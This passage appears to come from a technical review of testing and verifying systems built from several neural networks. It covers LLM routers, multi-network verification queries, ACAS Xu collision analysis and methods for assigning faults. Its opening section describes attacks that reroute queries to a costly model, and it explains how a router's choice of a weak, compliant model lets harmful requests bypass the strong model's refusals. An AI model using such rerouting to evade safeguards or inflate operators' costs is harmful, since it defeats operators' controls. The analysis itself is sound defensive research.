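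*When is Routing Meaningful?* (Huot, Kaisers and Lapata, 2026) uses nearly the same measure. A router that always picks the same model scores 1, while one that picks at random among N models scores 1/N on average. On a benchmark with 11 models, a language model prompted to act as the router scored about 0.6, compared with 0.09 for random choice. Its score was about the same whether queries had typing errors or were completely reworded. Routers that copy the best choice for similar past queries were very accurate with a set of artificial specialist models, but rewording cut their accuracy almost to the level of random choice. Real models overlap more than these specialists, so the effect may be weaker in practice.

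Unstable routing doesn't always matter. When *Routing Without Embeddings* (2026) corrupted 30% of the characters in each query, routing accuracy fell by only 1.0 to 1.4 percentage points. If two models would both answer correctly, switching between them lowers consistency but not accuracy. The useful figure is how often a change of model makes a right answer wrong or more expensive.

A router may also respond to the wrong feature of a query. *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?* (Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin, 2025) found that one router sent every simple programming and arithmetic question in the test to the strong model, GPT-4o, although the weak model, Mistral-7B, could answer them equally well. It sent only 4% of harmful requests to GPT-4o. Mistral-7B complied with all the harmful requests in the tests, while GPT-4o refused all those without a sophisticated disguise. The combined system would therefore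 comply with about 96% of plain harmful requests. GPT-4o's good safety score is almost useless for judging this system, because the router rarely uses GPT-4o for harmful requests. The test had only 50 harmful requests, and other routers behaved differently. One commercial router sent 69% of the harmful requests to its stronger model.

### Cost as a measure of robustness

An attacker may want a router to choose the expensive model, either to get better answers than the operator intended to provide or to run up the operator's bill. Shafran, Schuster and colleagues (2025), in *Rerouting LLM Routers*, therefore test a limit on how the system uses its models, such as

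queries sent to the strong model / all queries ≤ 50%.

They set four open-source routers to send about half of the queries to the strong model. On three benchmarks the actual share was 43–81%, and their attack raised it to 88–100%. The answers were mostly as good as before. On school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 44–50% to 63–67% because the strong model is better at them, so a test that measured only accuracy would count the attack as an improvement.

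The limit can also fail without an attacker. When Shafran and colleagues set the thresholds using general chat queries, the routers sent about 98% of the queries in two other benchmarks to the strong model. This ordinary change in the mix of queries was as bad for the operator's bill as the attack.

*RerouteGuard* (2026) reports attack success rates close to 90% against two of four routers and estimates that complete success doubles the cost. The factor depends on how much the router was saving. If s is the share of queries that normally go to the strong model, and the weak model's price is a fraction c of the strong model's, sending everything to the strong model multiplies the cost by

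1 / (s + (1 − s)c).

With c = 1/20, this is 1.9 for a router that normally sends half its queries to the strong model, and 6.9 for one that sends a tenth. Costs can therefore rise by the largest factor for the routers that normally save the most money.

A combined score can hide the increase. RouterArena's main score gives cost a tenth of the weight of accuracy and measures cost on a logarithmic scale from $0.0044 to $200 per 1,000 queries. For a router with 70% accuracy and a cost score of 0.6 out of 1, doubling the cost lowers the main score only from 69.0 to 68.1. To detect this kind of attack, an evaluator should report the cost ratio separately, as *HyDRA* (2026) does for a router in commercial use. In that test, the deployed version, with weights rounded to 8 bits, happened to be less sensitive to the attack than versions with higher precision. The engineers could only know this by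 testing the version they deployed.

An operator could enforce the limit by allowing a fixed number of calls to the strong model. An attacker could then use up those calls, so that other users' difficult queries would go to the weak model. The damage would be lower accuracy instead of higher cost. Shafran and colleagues suggest looking for users whose queries reach the strong model unusually often.

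Retraining the router creates a slower problem. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) warns that a router's past decisions can become training data for its next version. If the operator records only the chosen model's answer, the data don't show whether a cheaper model would have done as well. An attacker who submits many queries could also bias the next version, even if the current one passed every test.

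## Proving properties of several networks together

Certified cascades can issue false certificates because each member's proof covers only that member. An engineer can avoid this problem by giving a checker all the networks together with the connections between them, and looking for a proof about the whole system. Until December 2025, the checkers' common query language could not describe more than one network.

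### Merging networks into one file

In VNN-LIB 1.0, X0, X1 and so on always stand for the network's inputs, and Y0, Y1 and so on for its outputs. A query doesn't name the network, so there is no way to refer separately to the inputs of two networks. The language also allows only one array of inputs and one of outputs, which rules out a network that takes both an image and a speed reading.

To check a pipeline, engineers had to merge its networks into one file in ONNX, the usual exchange format for networks. In *VNN-LIB 2.0*, Roy, Antony and colleagues (2026) object that the deployed system doesn't run the merged file, so if the merging software makes a mistake, the proof is about the wrong function. Merging also wastes effort when the same network appears twice, as when comparing its outputs for two inputs. The checker treats the two copies as unrelated, so it can't reuse the bounds from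 one for the other.

Some systems are too awkward to merge into one network. One benchmark in VNN-COMP 2026 comes from databases that find records using a tree of networks, in which the first network's output decides which network runs next. Ladner and colleagues report that this switch was inconvenient or impossible for checkers to handle, so the proposers trained one larger network to replace the tree. The resulting proofs apply to the replacement rather than the original tree. The railway system has the same kind of switch between its detector and its five classifiers.

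CAISAR, a verification platform from CEA-List, automates the merging. *CAISAR* (Girard-Satabin, Alberti and colleagues, 2022) describes the platform as able to verify pipelines of several learned components. In the later version presented in *The CAISAR Platform* (Alberti, Bobot and colleagues, 2025), an engineer writes `nn2 @@ (nn1 @@ x)` to apply the first network to x and the second to the result. CAISAR then merges both networks into one file and sends it to existing checkers.

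Alberti and colleagues tried to prove properties of several networks together in two examples. In the first, two networks ran in sequence, and the final label had to stay correct when each input value changed by up to 0.01. The tool maraboupy reported that the property was invalid, while nnenum and PyRAT ran out of time after an hour. In the second, two networks with five inputs each had to give outputs within 0.125 of each other, and every tool ran out of time.

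Even the one definite answer is doubtful, because in another experiment in the same paper, maraboupy reported counterexamples to three aircraft collision-avoidance properties that should have had none. In that experiment, PyRAT settled six of ten properties, but only two after CAISAR merged a simple scaling step into the networks so that engineers could write distances in feet. CAISAR breaks arrays into single numbers, but checkers work best on whole arrays. Some of the difficulty may therefore come from the merging rather than the extra network.

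### Several networks in one query

Daggitt announced the new language on 14 December 2025 in *Release of Version 2.0 of VNN-LIB standard*, and Roy and colleagues set out its mathematical foundations in May 2026. Each network now has a name, and so does each of its inputs and outputs.

A convenient example is the pipeline that always outputs 0, in which f(x) = (x, x) feeds into g(u, v) = u − v. The following query is for the property that the output stays below 0.1 when x is between −1 and 1. (A complete file also begins with the version number.)

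```
 1  (declare-network f
 2     (declare-input  X real [1])
 3     (declare-output Y real [2]))
 4  (declare-network g
 5     (declare-input  U real [2])
 6     (declare-output V real [1]))
 7  (assert (and (>= X[0] -1.0) (<= X[0] 1.0)))
 8  (assert (== U[0] Y[0]))
 9  (assert (== U[1] Y[1]))
10  (assert (>= V[0] 0.1))
```

- Lines 1 to 3 declare f, which takes one real number and outputs two.
- Lines 4 to 6 declare g, which takes two and outputs one.
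- Line 7 limits the pipeline's input to the range from −1 to 1.
- Lines 8 and 9 connect the networks by requiring g's inputs to equal f's outputs.
- Line 10 describes the failure, a final output of 0.1 or more.

The assertions together describe a counterexample, as in a query about one network. The engineer matches the names f and g to two ONNX files when starting the checker, and these can be the same files the deployed system runs.

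Analyzing f and g separately loses the link between u and v. This query states the link, and a checker that keeps formulas can use it to trace both of g's inputs back to X and find that they cancel out. A checker that uses plain intervals would still fail at first, and would succeed only after dividing the range of X into at least 21 equal pieces.

The engineer can add `(equal-to f)` to a network's declaration to state that it refers to the same file as f. Adding `(isomorphic-to f)` states that the network has the same structure as f but may have different weights, for example after retraining. In either case, the checker can transfer bounds from one network to the other.

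If the engineers round the speed-sign classifier's weights to 8 bits, they could use these declarations to write a query with both the original and rounded networks and prove that their scores never differ by more than a stated amount. However, version 2.0 doesn't allow comparisons between numbers of different types. If the two networks output different types, the engineers can declare everything as `real`, which lets the checker ignore rounding during the calculation. The proof would then cover the change in the weights but not the change in the arithmetic.

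### Code between the networks

In the railway system, ordinary software runs between the detector and the classifiers. It discards objects with low scores, picks a classifier, cuts the object out of the camera image and resizes the crop. VNN-LIB 2.0 can describe only some of these steps, because its assertions consist of comparisons, joined by "and" and "or", between sums, differences and products.

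The choice of classifier fits this format. In outline, a counterexample is

```
(detector picks "speed sign"  and  speed-sign classifier is wrong)
or
(detector picks "main signal" and  main-signal classifier is wrong)
or ...
```

Each alternative gives the checker another case to settle.

Cropping is much harder to describe. An assertion can refer to the pixel X[0,2], but the indices must be constants, and the detector computes a new frame position for every image. An engineer could list each possible frame as an alternative, but if each of a frame's four edges can fall on any of 11 pixels, a single sign requires 11⁴ = 14,641 alternatives.

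The engineer could instead put the cropping step into an ONNX file. The format has operators for such steps, but few checkers support them. Alberti and colleagues restrict CAISAR to simple arithmetic partly because checkers rarely accept ONNX's "if" operator. In the 2026 competition, the developer of a new tool called Agate listed operations the tool couldn't handle, including dynamic slicing, which means cutting out a part whose position or size depends on the input.

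Version 2.0 also has practical limits. All the files in a query must use the same version of ONNX's operators, which could be a problem if different companies supply the detector and the classifiers. A checker may accept only queries about one network and still comply with the standard. Two programs that compute f's output can also differ in the last digit, and a strict check of the equalities in lines 8 and 9 would then reject the counterexample.

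### Several networks in the 2026 competition

Every benchmark in the main track of VNN-COMP 2026 was available in version 2.0, but most involved only one network. The table lists the benchmarks that clearly combined several components. It also includes two benchmarks that existed only in version 2.0 and were based on the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks.

| Benchmark | What it combines | Queries | Most settled by one tool | Tools that settled this many |
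|---|---|---|---|---|
| cGAN | Image generator and a network that estimates distance | 21 | 20 | 2 |
| Distribution shift | Image generator and digit classifier | 72 | 72 | 6 |
| LinearizeNN | Image generator and aircraft taxiing controller | 60 | 60 | 9 |
| cersyve | Safety certificate, control policy and model of motion | 12 | 12 | 3 |
| LSNC-ReLU | Controller, stability function and model of a drone's motion | 80 | 80 | 2 |
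| Isomorphic ACAS Xu | Probably two networks with the same structure | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| Monotonic ACAS Xu | Probably two runs of one network | 50 | 50 | 4 |

In the first five benchmarks, the proposers had merged the components into one file. The checkers did well on them, although on LSNC-ReLU two tools settled all 80 queries and the next best settled only nine. These results don't show that a checker could handle the railway's pipeline. In most of the benchmarks only two to six input numbers can vary, even where the merged network has millions of weights, whereas the railway's detector takes a whole camera image.

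Ladner and colleagues had not received descriptions of the two ACAS Xu benchmarks when they wrote their report, so the entries in the table are based on the benchmarks' names. On the isomorphic benchmark, α,β-CROWN proved 46 properties and found four counterexamples. PyRAT proved 40 properties but found none of the counterexamples. Vibecheck settled 38 queries and CORA settled 32. A year earlier, every checker had failed to settle CAISAR's comparison of two five-input networks. The newer results look like progress, but the queries and time limits may have differed a lot.

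All 50 properties in the monotonic benchmark were false, so it provides no evidence about whether tools can prove such properties. Four tools found a counterexample to every one. Judging by their names, both benchmarks compare outputs. If so, no query in the competition required a checker to take two networks in separate files and trace the output of one into the other.

### Assume-guarantee contracts

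An engineer can also avoid analysing the networks together, by agreeing on what passes between them. Păsăreanu and colleagues describe the basic rule for proving a property P of a system with two components:

1. Choose a condition A on the data that pass from the first component to the second.
2. Prove that the first component's output always meets A.
3. Prove that the second component achieves P whenever its input meets A.

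P then holds for the whole system. Each proof can use whatever tool suits its component, and if a new version of the first component still meets A, the second proof remains valid.

The hard part is choosing A. For the two small networks above, suppose A is "u and v are each between −1 and 1". The first network meets this condition, but the condition is too weak to prove that the output is below 0.1. If A is "u equals v", both proofs succeed. Păsăreanu and colleagues say that finding such conditions is typically a difficult manual process, though software can automate parts of it for some kinds of system.

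The main example is a car that must stop within three seconds when a traffic light turns red. A network labels the camera image, and a braking system acts on the label. The contract for the braking system and the vehicle is straightforward. If the label is "red", the speed must reach zero within three seconds. The contract for the network should be that it outputs "red" whenever the image shows a red light, but nobody has a formula for "shows a red light".

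Păsăreanu and colleagues replace this condition with regions around known images. They group training images that have the same label into clusters, each with a centre c and a radius r. A solver then tries to prove that the network gives that label to every image within r of c. The network's contract is the set of regions for which the proof succeeds.

Unless the regions cover every image of a red light that the camera could take, this contract does not imply that the car stops at red lights. The paper's example is a colour image of 1,000 by 600 pixels, which has 256^1,800,000 possible versions, so no practical number of regions could be known to cover them all. The researchers acknowledge that their evidence is conditional and propose a run-time guard, a program that checks whether each new image falls within a region and triggers a fail-safe action if it doesn't. If most real images fall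 outside the regions, the car will spend most of its time in fail-safe mode.

Like global properties, contracts are easier to state when the inputs have a physical meaning. For the ACAS Xu networks, the same researchers verified 177 regions, ruling out every wrong answer in 125 and only particular wrong answers in the other 52. An aviation expert can read such a region as a range of distances, angles and speeds and judge whether the network's answer is sensible.

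One network often passes another an embedding, which is a list of numbers that represents a text or an image. An engineer can set a limit for each number, but may not be able to say which texts or images satisfy the limits.

An image generator offers a partial solution. In LinearizeNN, a generator produces an image from an aircraft's distance from the centre line of a taxiway, its heading error, and two numbers that represent changes in the surroundings. The controller steers by this image. Engineers can therefore write the condition in metres and degrees. However, the proof covers only images that the generator can produce, so it doesn't apply in fog if the generator never produces foggy images.

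Proofs that use contracts can also cover ordinary code and physics. *Compositional Neural-Cyber-Physical System Verification in the Interactive Theorem Prover of Your Choice* (2026) starts from a safety property of the whole system and derives a specification for the network. A network checker checks the network against that specification. Engineers separately prove that the rest of the system is safe with any network that meets it, using a theorem prover, a program that checks each step of a mathematical argument. Unlike VNN-LIB, a theorem prover can express loops and the laws of motion, but people have to supply much of the argument.

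### Forty-five networks that take turns

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its original design stored the right manoeuvre for each situation in a very large table, and an early prototype compressed the table by a factor of 1,000 into 45 networks. Once a second, the system gives one of five advisories: no turn, or a weak (1.5 degrees per second) or strong (3 degrees per second) turn to the left or right.

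Each network handles one combination of the previous advisory (five possible values) and the time until the two aircraft are at the same altitude (nine possible values). The system therefore switches between networks during an encounter, and each network's output helps determine which network runs next.

Most research has verified these networks one at a time. The 186 queries in the standard benchmark cover ten properties. Four of the properties apply to all 45 networks, and the other six apply to one network each. For example, one property requires the network to command a turn if the other aircraft is straight ahead and approaching. In 2026, the tools that settled every query proved 139 of them and found counterexamples to the other 47.

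All of these results concern a single decision. If the system alternates between commanding strong left and strong right turns, every decision satisfies the property that the network commands a turn, but the turns cancel out and the aircraft flies almost straight towards the other one. Conversely, a counterexample to a property is one questionable advisory, which the next advisory might correct.

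An early test suggested that the networks were not fully consistent. Girard-Satabin and colleagues mirrored the inputs, which should also mirror the correct answer. The networks gave the expected answer in 89.7% of cases when the previous advisory was no turn, and in 95.3% to 99.8% of cases after the other advisories. To prove such a property for every input, a checker would need to compare different networks, because mirroring a situation that follows a weak left turn produces one that follows a weak right turn. VNN-LIB 2.0 can express this comparison.

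### From a collision back to its causes

Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, examined the closed loop, in which the networks' advisories move the aircraft and the new position becomes the next input. The system operates when the aircraft are within 60,760 feet of each other, and a collision means that they come within 500 feet at the same altitude. If both fly at the maximum speed of 1,200 feet per second, a head-on approach takes

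(60,760 − 500) / 2,400 ≈ 25 seconds,

or 25 decisions. Five options at each decision give about 3 × 10¹⁷ possible sequences of advisories, and slower encounters last much longer.

Bak and Tran therefore worked backwards:

1. They divided all the possible collision states into small cells by position, speed and heading.
2. For each cell and each advisory that could have led to it, they calculated exactly where the aircraft could have been one second earlier.
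3. They rounded those earlier states to a grid and ran the relevant networks on each grid point. If a network gave a different advisory, that state couldn't have led to the collision, and they dropped it.
4. They repeated this until no earlier states remained, or until they reached a state in which the aircraft were still out of range.

The system is safe if every backward path ends before reaching the edge of the operating range. If one reaches the edge, the system might get from a normal start to a collision. The method works for networks of any size or type, provided they have few inputs, because it only runs the networks and doesn't analyse their internals.

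The method analyses a slightly different system, one that rounds its inputs before each decision. When Bak and Tran couldn't prove this system safe, they made the grid finer until they found encounters in which the original networks, without rounding, also led to collisions.

These collisions occurred under very favourable assumptions. The sensors were perfect, the aircraft obeyed each advisory immediately, and the other aircraft flew straight at a constant speed. A real system would have to handle these conditions too, so the prototype can't be safe in general. A proof of safety under the same assumptions would have been much weaker evidence, because it would not have covered noisy sensors or an aircraft that turns.

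Bak and Tran obtained a proof for a narrower range of speeds of the system's own aircraft. The proof applies to the version with rounding, so engineers relying on it would have to build the rounding step into the aircraft. The analysis also checks for collisions only once a second, and at a closing speed of 2,400 feet per second, two aircraft can pass within 500 feet between checks. Bak and Tran note that they could extend the method to continuous time by enlarging the sets of states.

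### Proofs that cover every later step

Some newer work avoids following an encounter step by step. In the cersyve benchmark, a network called a safety certificate marks out a set of states, and the checker has to prove two things about it:

- Every state in the set is safe.
- From any state in the set, the next step leads to a state that is also in the set.

If both hold, a system that starts in the set never leaves it, so it is safe at every later step. The checker only has to analyse one step, so the length of the encounter doesn't matter. The 12 queries in 2026 ended in six proofs and six counterexamples. The systems are small, and the developers had to train a certificate for each one.

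The same idea makes an assume-guarantee contract circular, because the guarantee after one decision is the assumption for the next. Păsăreanu and colleagues point out that such contracts need an inductive argument, for example over time, to be sound. For ACAS Xu, the set would have to include positions, headings, speeds, the previous advisory and the time until the aircraft are at the same altitude. The second condition would have to hold for whichever of the 45 networks runs next.

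No such set can contain every normal starting state across the prototype's full range of speeds, because Bak and Tran found paths from some of those states to a collision. To find one, engineers would have to change the networks or restrict the conditions in which the aircraft flies.

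## Testing a whole system and finding the network at fault

Verification tools cannot yet prove properties of a pipeline as large as the railway's, so its engineers rely on tests. An end-to-end test doesn't show which network failed, and tests of individual networks miss faults that arise between them. A compromise is to run the whole system and inspect each network's output.

To judge those outputs, the engineers need to know the correct ones. Anyone can read the speed limit from a camera image, but it is harder to say exactly where the detector's frame should lie around a sign partly hidden by fog. If a network outputs an embedding, nobody can say which numbers are right. Software testers call this the test-oracle problem, where an oracle is any means of telling a right output from a wrong one. Even when a right answer exists, someone has to label it for every network in the pipeline.

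### Metamorphic relations

A metamorphic relation lets a tester check an output without knowing the right answer. The tester changes an input in a way that should have a predictable effect on the output, then compares the outputs from before and after the change. *MarMot* (2023) gives the example of a classifier whose output should stay almost the same when a picture becomes slightly brighter.

Detectors need other relations because they output a list of objects. In *Metamorphic Testing for Object Detection Systems* (2019), the tester pastes an extra object into a photograph, and the detector should still find everything it found before. *Metamorphic Testing of Vision-Language Action-Enabled Robots* (2026) describes another type of relation, from search software, in which a query with an added filter should return a subset of the original results. Adding fog to an image should likewise leave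 a subset of the original signs, because fog can hide a sign but can't create one. If the detector finds a new sign in the foggy image, it has made a mistake on one of the two images.

Chowdhury and D'Souza use four relations for the railway detector:

- Every object it finds in the altered image is one it also found in the original.
- For each object found in both, the two frames have an overlap above 0.9 (the area they share divided by the area they cover together).
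- The object's label stays the same.
- The altered image triggers no classifier that the original did not.

Each classifier has a single relation, that its label stays the same.

The overlap rule is strict enough that a square frame 40 pixels wide can shift sideways by 2 pixels (38/42 = 0.905) but not by 3 (37/43 = 0.860). Requiring identical frames would be even stricter, but *MultiTest* (2024) warns that this causes many false alarms because frames drift slightly even when nothing is wrong.

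As with local robustness, a network can satisfy a relation and still be wrong. For example, a detector that finds nothing in fog passes, because an empty list is a subset of any list.

### How SETA assigns blame

SETA, the method that Chowdhury and D'Souza built on these relations, works as follows:

1. Run the system on an original input, and record which networks run and what each one outputs.
2. Alter the input, run the system again and record the same information.
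3. Give each network i a score Sᵢ, which is 1 if all its relations hold and 0 if any of them fails.
4. Multiply the scores. If the product is 0, count the test as a system failure.
5. After all the tests, calculate each network's failure contribution, FCᵢ.
6. Divide each failure contribution by the sum of them all, which gives the attribution score αᵢ.

In symbols:

```
S   = S1 × S2 × ... × Sm
FCi = (failures in which Si = 0) / (all failures)
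αi  = FCi / (FC1 + FC2 + ... + FCm)
```

Suppose that the engineers test the detector and two classifiers and record ten failures, with these scores:

| Failures | Detector | Speed-sign classifier | Main-signal classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The failure contributions are 0.6, 0.8 and 0.2, which add up to 1.6. Dividing by 1.6 gives attribution scores of 0.375, 0.5 and 0.125, so the engineers would look at the speed-sign classifier first.

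That could be the wrong choice. In the first five failures, the classifier may have misread the sign only because the detector framed it badly. Fixing the detector would then remove those five failures, and perhaps the one it shares with the main-signal classifier. The scores would be the same if fog had confused the detector and the classifier separately.

Chowdhury and D'Souza acknowledge that SETA measures correlation, not causation, but suggest that sufficiently comprehensive relations would bring its scores close to causal ones. Better relations would not help in this example, because the classifier's output changed in all five tests. *A Counterfactual Reasoning Framework for Fault Diagnosis in Robot Perception Systems* (2025) describes a similar ambiguity in robots, where two different causes can trigger the same reliability test.

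The method can also fail to count a missed sign against the detector. Unlike the formula, the published algorithm adds an extra count to any network that ran on only one of the two versions of the input. Suppose that fog hides the only speed sign from the detector, so the classifier runs only on the clear image. The detector still satisfies all four of its relations, so its score is 1. If the software treats the classifier's missing output as a mismatch, the classifier receives two counts and the detector none. If the software ignores the missing output, the test doesn't count as a failure at all. Chowdhury and D'Souza also describe a stricter relation, which requires exactly the same set of later networks to run both times. Adding it to the detector's list would fix the problem.

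### Results on three systems

For the railway test, Chowdhury and D'Souza took images from RailSem19, a collection of scenes from a train's point of view, and altered them with a software library that offers 15 types of corruption at five levels of severity. They published attribution scores for ten of the types, including these five:

| Corruption | Detector | Speed-sign classifier | Main-signal classifier | Sum |
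|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness | 0.50 | 0.35 | 0.20 | 1.05 |
| Fog | 0.45 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.85 |
| Motion blur | 0.41 | 0.26 | 0.17 | 0.84 |
| Snow | 0.22 | 0.13 | 0.03 | 0.38 |
| Impulse noise | 0.07 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 |

These figures are probably error rates, since the paper describes them as each network's erroneous predictions. If so, the detector broke at least one of its relations in 45% of the foggy tests. The figures can't be attribution scores as defined, because those would add up to 1 for each corruption. They also can't be failure contributions, because every failure involves at least one network with a score of 0. Failure contributions would therefore add up to 1 or more, and nine of the ten published sums are below 1.

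The detector has the highest figure for all ten corruptions, so it is a reasonable place to start. But some of the difference may come from its harder test, since the detector has to satisfy four relations, including the strict one on overlap, while each classifier has to satisfy one.

Only two of the five classifiers ran during the experiment. The other three kept their default score of 0, the same score a classifier that never failed would get. Such a report should therefore include how often each network ran.

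The second system was an ensemble of three image classifiers, tested on corrupted CIFAR-10 pictures. Here SETA estimated each member's accuracy from the share of its outputs that stayed the same:

| Member | Estimated accuracy | Measured accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 84.94% | 83.09% |
| VGG16 | 81.74% | 79.84% |
| Custom network | 81.33% | 80.00% |

All the estimates are within 2 percentage points. Chowdhury and D'Souza conclude that the custom network is the weakest, but VGG16's measured accuracy is 0.16 points lower. That gap is too small to matter, so it is fair to conclude that the two are about equally accurate. The estimates also measure stability rather than accuracy, so they would be too high for a classifier that makes the same mistakes in all weather conditions.

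The ensemble was 86.63% accurate, better than any member, because the other members can correct one that is wrong. But under SETA's definition, the system fails whenever any member's output changes, even if the final answer stays the same. The custom network's output changed in 18.7% of tests, so at least that many count as system failures, although the ensemble gave a wrong answer on only 13.4% of pictures. If the members' changes were independent, 44% of tests would count as failures. In the pipeline, a failure is also counted when the frame around a distant pole moves by three pixels and the speed limit is still right. Engineers can avoid this by defining a failure as a change in the final output and using the networks' scores only to investigate its cause.

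The third test was on text recognition. A recogniser passed if its text for the altered picture was within two edits of its text for the original, where an edit inserts, deletes or replaces one character. Of seven pictures, three passed under every alteration and one under none, and the average pass rate was 60.7%. Two edits may be a sensible tolerance for a paragraph, but they could change "40" on a speed sign to "80" or delete it. The results are listed by picture, not by network, so they don't show whether SETA can identify the network at fault.

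### Injecting errors between components

To establish the cause of a failure, an engineer has to intervene in the system. In fault injection, the engineer corrupts one component's output and measures the effect on the whole system.

*MoDitector* reports a test of this kind on Pylot, an open-source driving system, in a simulator. The researchers took 100 drives that had gone normally and added random errors to the output of one module at a time:

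| Altered output | Smallest error | Drives that failed | Largest error | Drives that failed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frames around detected objects | 10% | 3% | 50% | 19% |
| Predicted paths of other vehicles | 0.1 m | 1% | 1 m | 45% |
| The car's planned path | 0.1 m | 3% | 0.5 m | 31% |

The system tolerated nearly all the small errors. The table doesn't show which module matters most, because a 50% change in a frame and a one-metre shift in a path have no common scale. Predicted and planned paths can be compared at a shift of 0.5 metres, where prediction errors caused 17% of drives to fail and planning errors caused 31% to fail. Random errors may be milder than real ones, which can all be in the same direction for several seconds.

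In Nascimento and colleagues' simulated intersection, missing vehicles were the most dangerous error, and the effect of other errors depended on their direction or size. Rotating all perceived positions 25 degrees to the right raised the odds of a collision about sevenfold, but rotating them to the left had no significant effect, probably because of the direction of the traffic. A delay of 0.29 seconds made no significant difference, while a delay of 0.58 seconds tripled the odds.

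The other measure, the closest distance between the car and another vehicle, is harder to interpret. It averaged 8.62 metres without injected errors and 7.02 metres with them. In half of the injection settings, the software made one random draw at the start of each run to determine whether to introduce an error. The probability ranged from 1% to 50%, and only about 18% of these runs contained an error. Even if the distance had been zero in every run with an error, the average for these settings would have fallen by only about 1.57 metres (0.182 × 8.62), but it fell by 1.73. Some other difference between the runs with and without injection must explain part of the drop. The collision figures look more reliable because they rise with the probability of an error, as expected. Probabilities of 1% and 5% had no significant effect, while 50% multiplied the odds of a collision by 8.5.

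This kind of test needs little computing power. Nascimento and colleagues ran all their simulations on a laptop with 8 gigabytes of memory, because they used no real detector. But the test measures only how harmful each error would be. To estimate the risk, engineers also need to know how often their own detector makes each error.

Engineers can also inject errors into training data. In *Understanding the Resilience of Neural Network Ensembles against Faulty Training Data*, Chan, Narayanan and colleagues mislabelled 30% of a set of German road signs and trained seven networks on it. One network classified a 70 sign as a right-hand bend, but the networks' combined vote was still correct by four to three. With 50% of the labels wrong, four of the seven misclassified the sign. The researchers measure the damage by the share of inputs that a network classifies correctly after clean training but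 not after faulty training. This method takes much more computation than injecting errors at an interface, because every network has to be retrained for each type and amount of error.

### Replacing one output with the correct one

In component replacement, the engineer takes a failed test, replaces one component's output with the correct one, and reruns everything after it. If the failure disappears, that component's error was necessary for the failure. *CausalFlow* (2026) defines responsibility in much the same way for the steps of a language-model agent.

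This would resolve the five ambiguous failures in the SETA example. The engineers could take the frame that the detector chose in the clear image, use it to crop the sign from the foggy image, and give that crop to the classifier. If the classifier now labels the sign correctly, the bad frame caused the failure, but if it still gets the sign wrong, fog alone is enough to cause the error. The engineers don't need to label anything by hand if the frame from the clear image was good.

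Sun, wangdexian and colleagues (2026), in *When Good OCR Is Not Enough*, applied replacement to a system that answers questions about scanned documents. One network recognises the text, others retrieve relevant passages, and a language model writes the answer. With recognised text, the system answered 73.5% of questions correctly on average, and with correct text 89.8%. Recognition errors therefore cost about 16 points, and about 10 points of error remain that a perfect recogniser would not remove. (The paper also puts accuracy with correct text at 100%, but the lower figure fits its other results.)

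The researchers also compared the retrieved passages, which showed where the damage occurred. On very long or very wide pages, recognition errors lowered both the share of evidence retrieved and answer accuracy by 20 to 22 points, so most of the harm came from failing to find the right passage. On documents where underlining, colour or crossed-out text carries meaning, retrieval fell by only 11 points but accuracy fell by 41. The system often found the right passage, but the language model couldn't interpret it without the formatting. In one contract, a crossed-out "ninety (90)" stood before "sixty (60) days", and the recogniser copied every character but dropped the line through the first number.

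A component test would hardly reveal this. Recognition accuracy averaged 82.9% on the documents with meaningful formatting and 80.5% on those with watermarks, but the system answered about 53% of questions correctly on the first group and 90% on the second. The researchers wrote the first group's questions to refer to formatting, so the gap shows how much damage losing formatting can do, but not how often that happens.

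To produce the correct text, annotators corrected 570 documents (3,402 pages) and had to revise about two thirds of the documents once or twice before they passed inspection. A simulator can supply correct outputs without this work, because the software knows where every object is. *MoDitector* used this to check its own method of assigning blame. It reran collisions that it had blamed on perception, this time with perfect perception, and 89.2% of them disappeared. When it did the same for prediction, 89.3% disappeared.

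For planning and control it was 100%, but that is weak evidence. There is no single correct path or steering command, so the researchers substituted immediate braking, which would probably prevent many collisions that another module had caused. A stronger check would be to replace each module in turn for every collision and see whether only replacing the suspected one prevents it.

Replacing one component at a time can also point to two components or to none. If the classifier misreads a sign only when the frame is off-centre and the fog is thick, either a better detector or a better classifier would prevent the failure, so both look responsible. If the detector misses a sign that the classifier would also have misread, correcting only one of them does not prevent the failure. Engineers therefore sometimes have to replace components in pairs.

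### Searching a simulator for failures

The methods so far need a set of test cases, and ordinary cases may contain few failures. A search program creates its own test cases. It runs simulated drives, measures how close the car comes to a collision in each, and alters the most dangerous ones to try to make them worse.

Such a search tends to find the failures that are easiest to cause, and these often have no single cause. *MoDitector* reports 363 collisions from running two earlier search tools on Pylot. In 237 of them (65%), either several modules had made errors or no single module could be blamed.

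*MoDitector* instead searches for collisions in which one chosen module fails while the others work. Its search score rises with that module's error and falls with the other modules' errors and the car's distance from other vehicles. A successful drive ends in a collision, with errors in only the chosen module during the final half second.

This requires judging each module without blaming it for bad inputs. If the detector places a car one metre too far left, the program moves the car's true path one metre left before comparing it with the predicted path. It judges the planner by checking whether the planned path hits any object at the position the earlier modules reported. The railway's engineers could likewise judge the classifier only on crops that a person can read.

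Across four road layouts and four modules, *MoDitector* found 216.7 single-module collisions on average, compared with 79.0 for the best earlier tool. Each simulated drive took about three minutes, almost all of it in the simulator. Each search tested one module on one layout for three hours, so all sixteen combinations take 48 hours, or 144 with the study's three repetitions. The method discards collisions in which several modules were at fault, and these made up most of the collisions in the earlier test.

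### When no network is at fault

The faulty component may be ordinary software. *Hierarchical Fault Localization for Autonomous Driving Systems* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a bug in Apollo, Baidu's driving system. A car failed to overtake a nearly stationary vehicle because the prediction module wrongly predicted that the vehicle would get in the way. A filter in the module had a wrong condition and discarded valid paths before the module selected one. The module has more than 29,000 lines of code, so after identifying it as the source, developers would still have to search it for the bug.

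Their tool, HINT, uses language models to examine a recording of the failure. For each suspicious module, it checks whether the inputs explain the output, which helps to distinguish a fault that began there from one the module passed on. It then compares the module's code with its documentation. For 77.8% of real bugs, the part of the code at fault was among HINT's first five suggestions. HINT needs the recording, the documentation and the source code, but it doesn't need to rerun the simulation. Comparing code with documentation can't reveal a fault in a network's weights, so HINT could find an error in the software that crops the railway's signs but not why a classifier misreads them.

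## Teams of language-model agents

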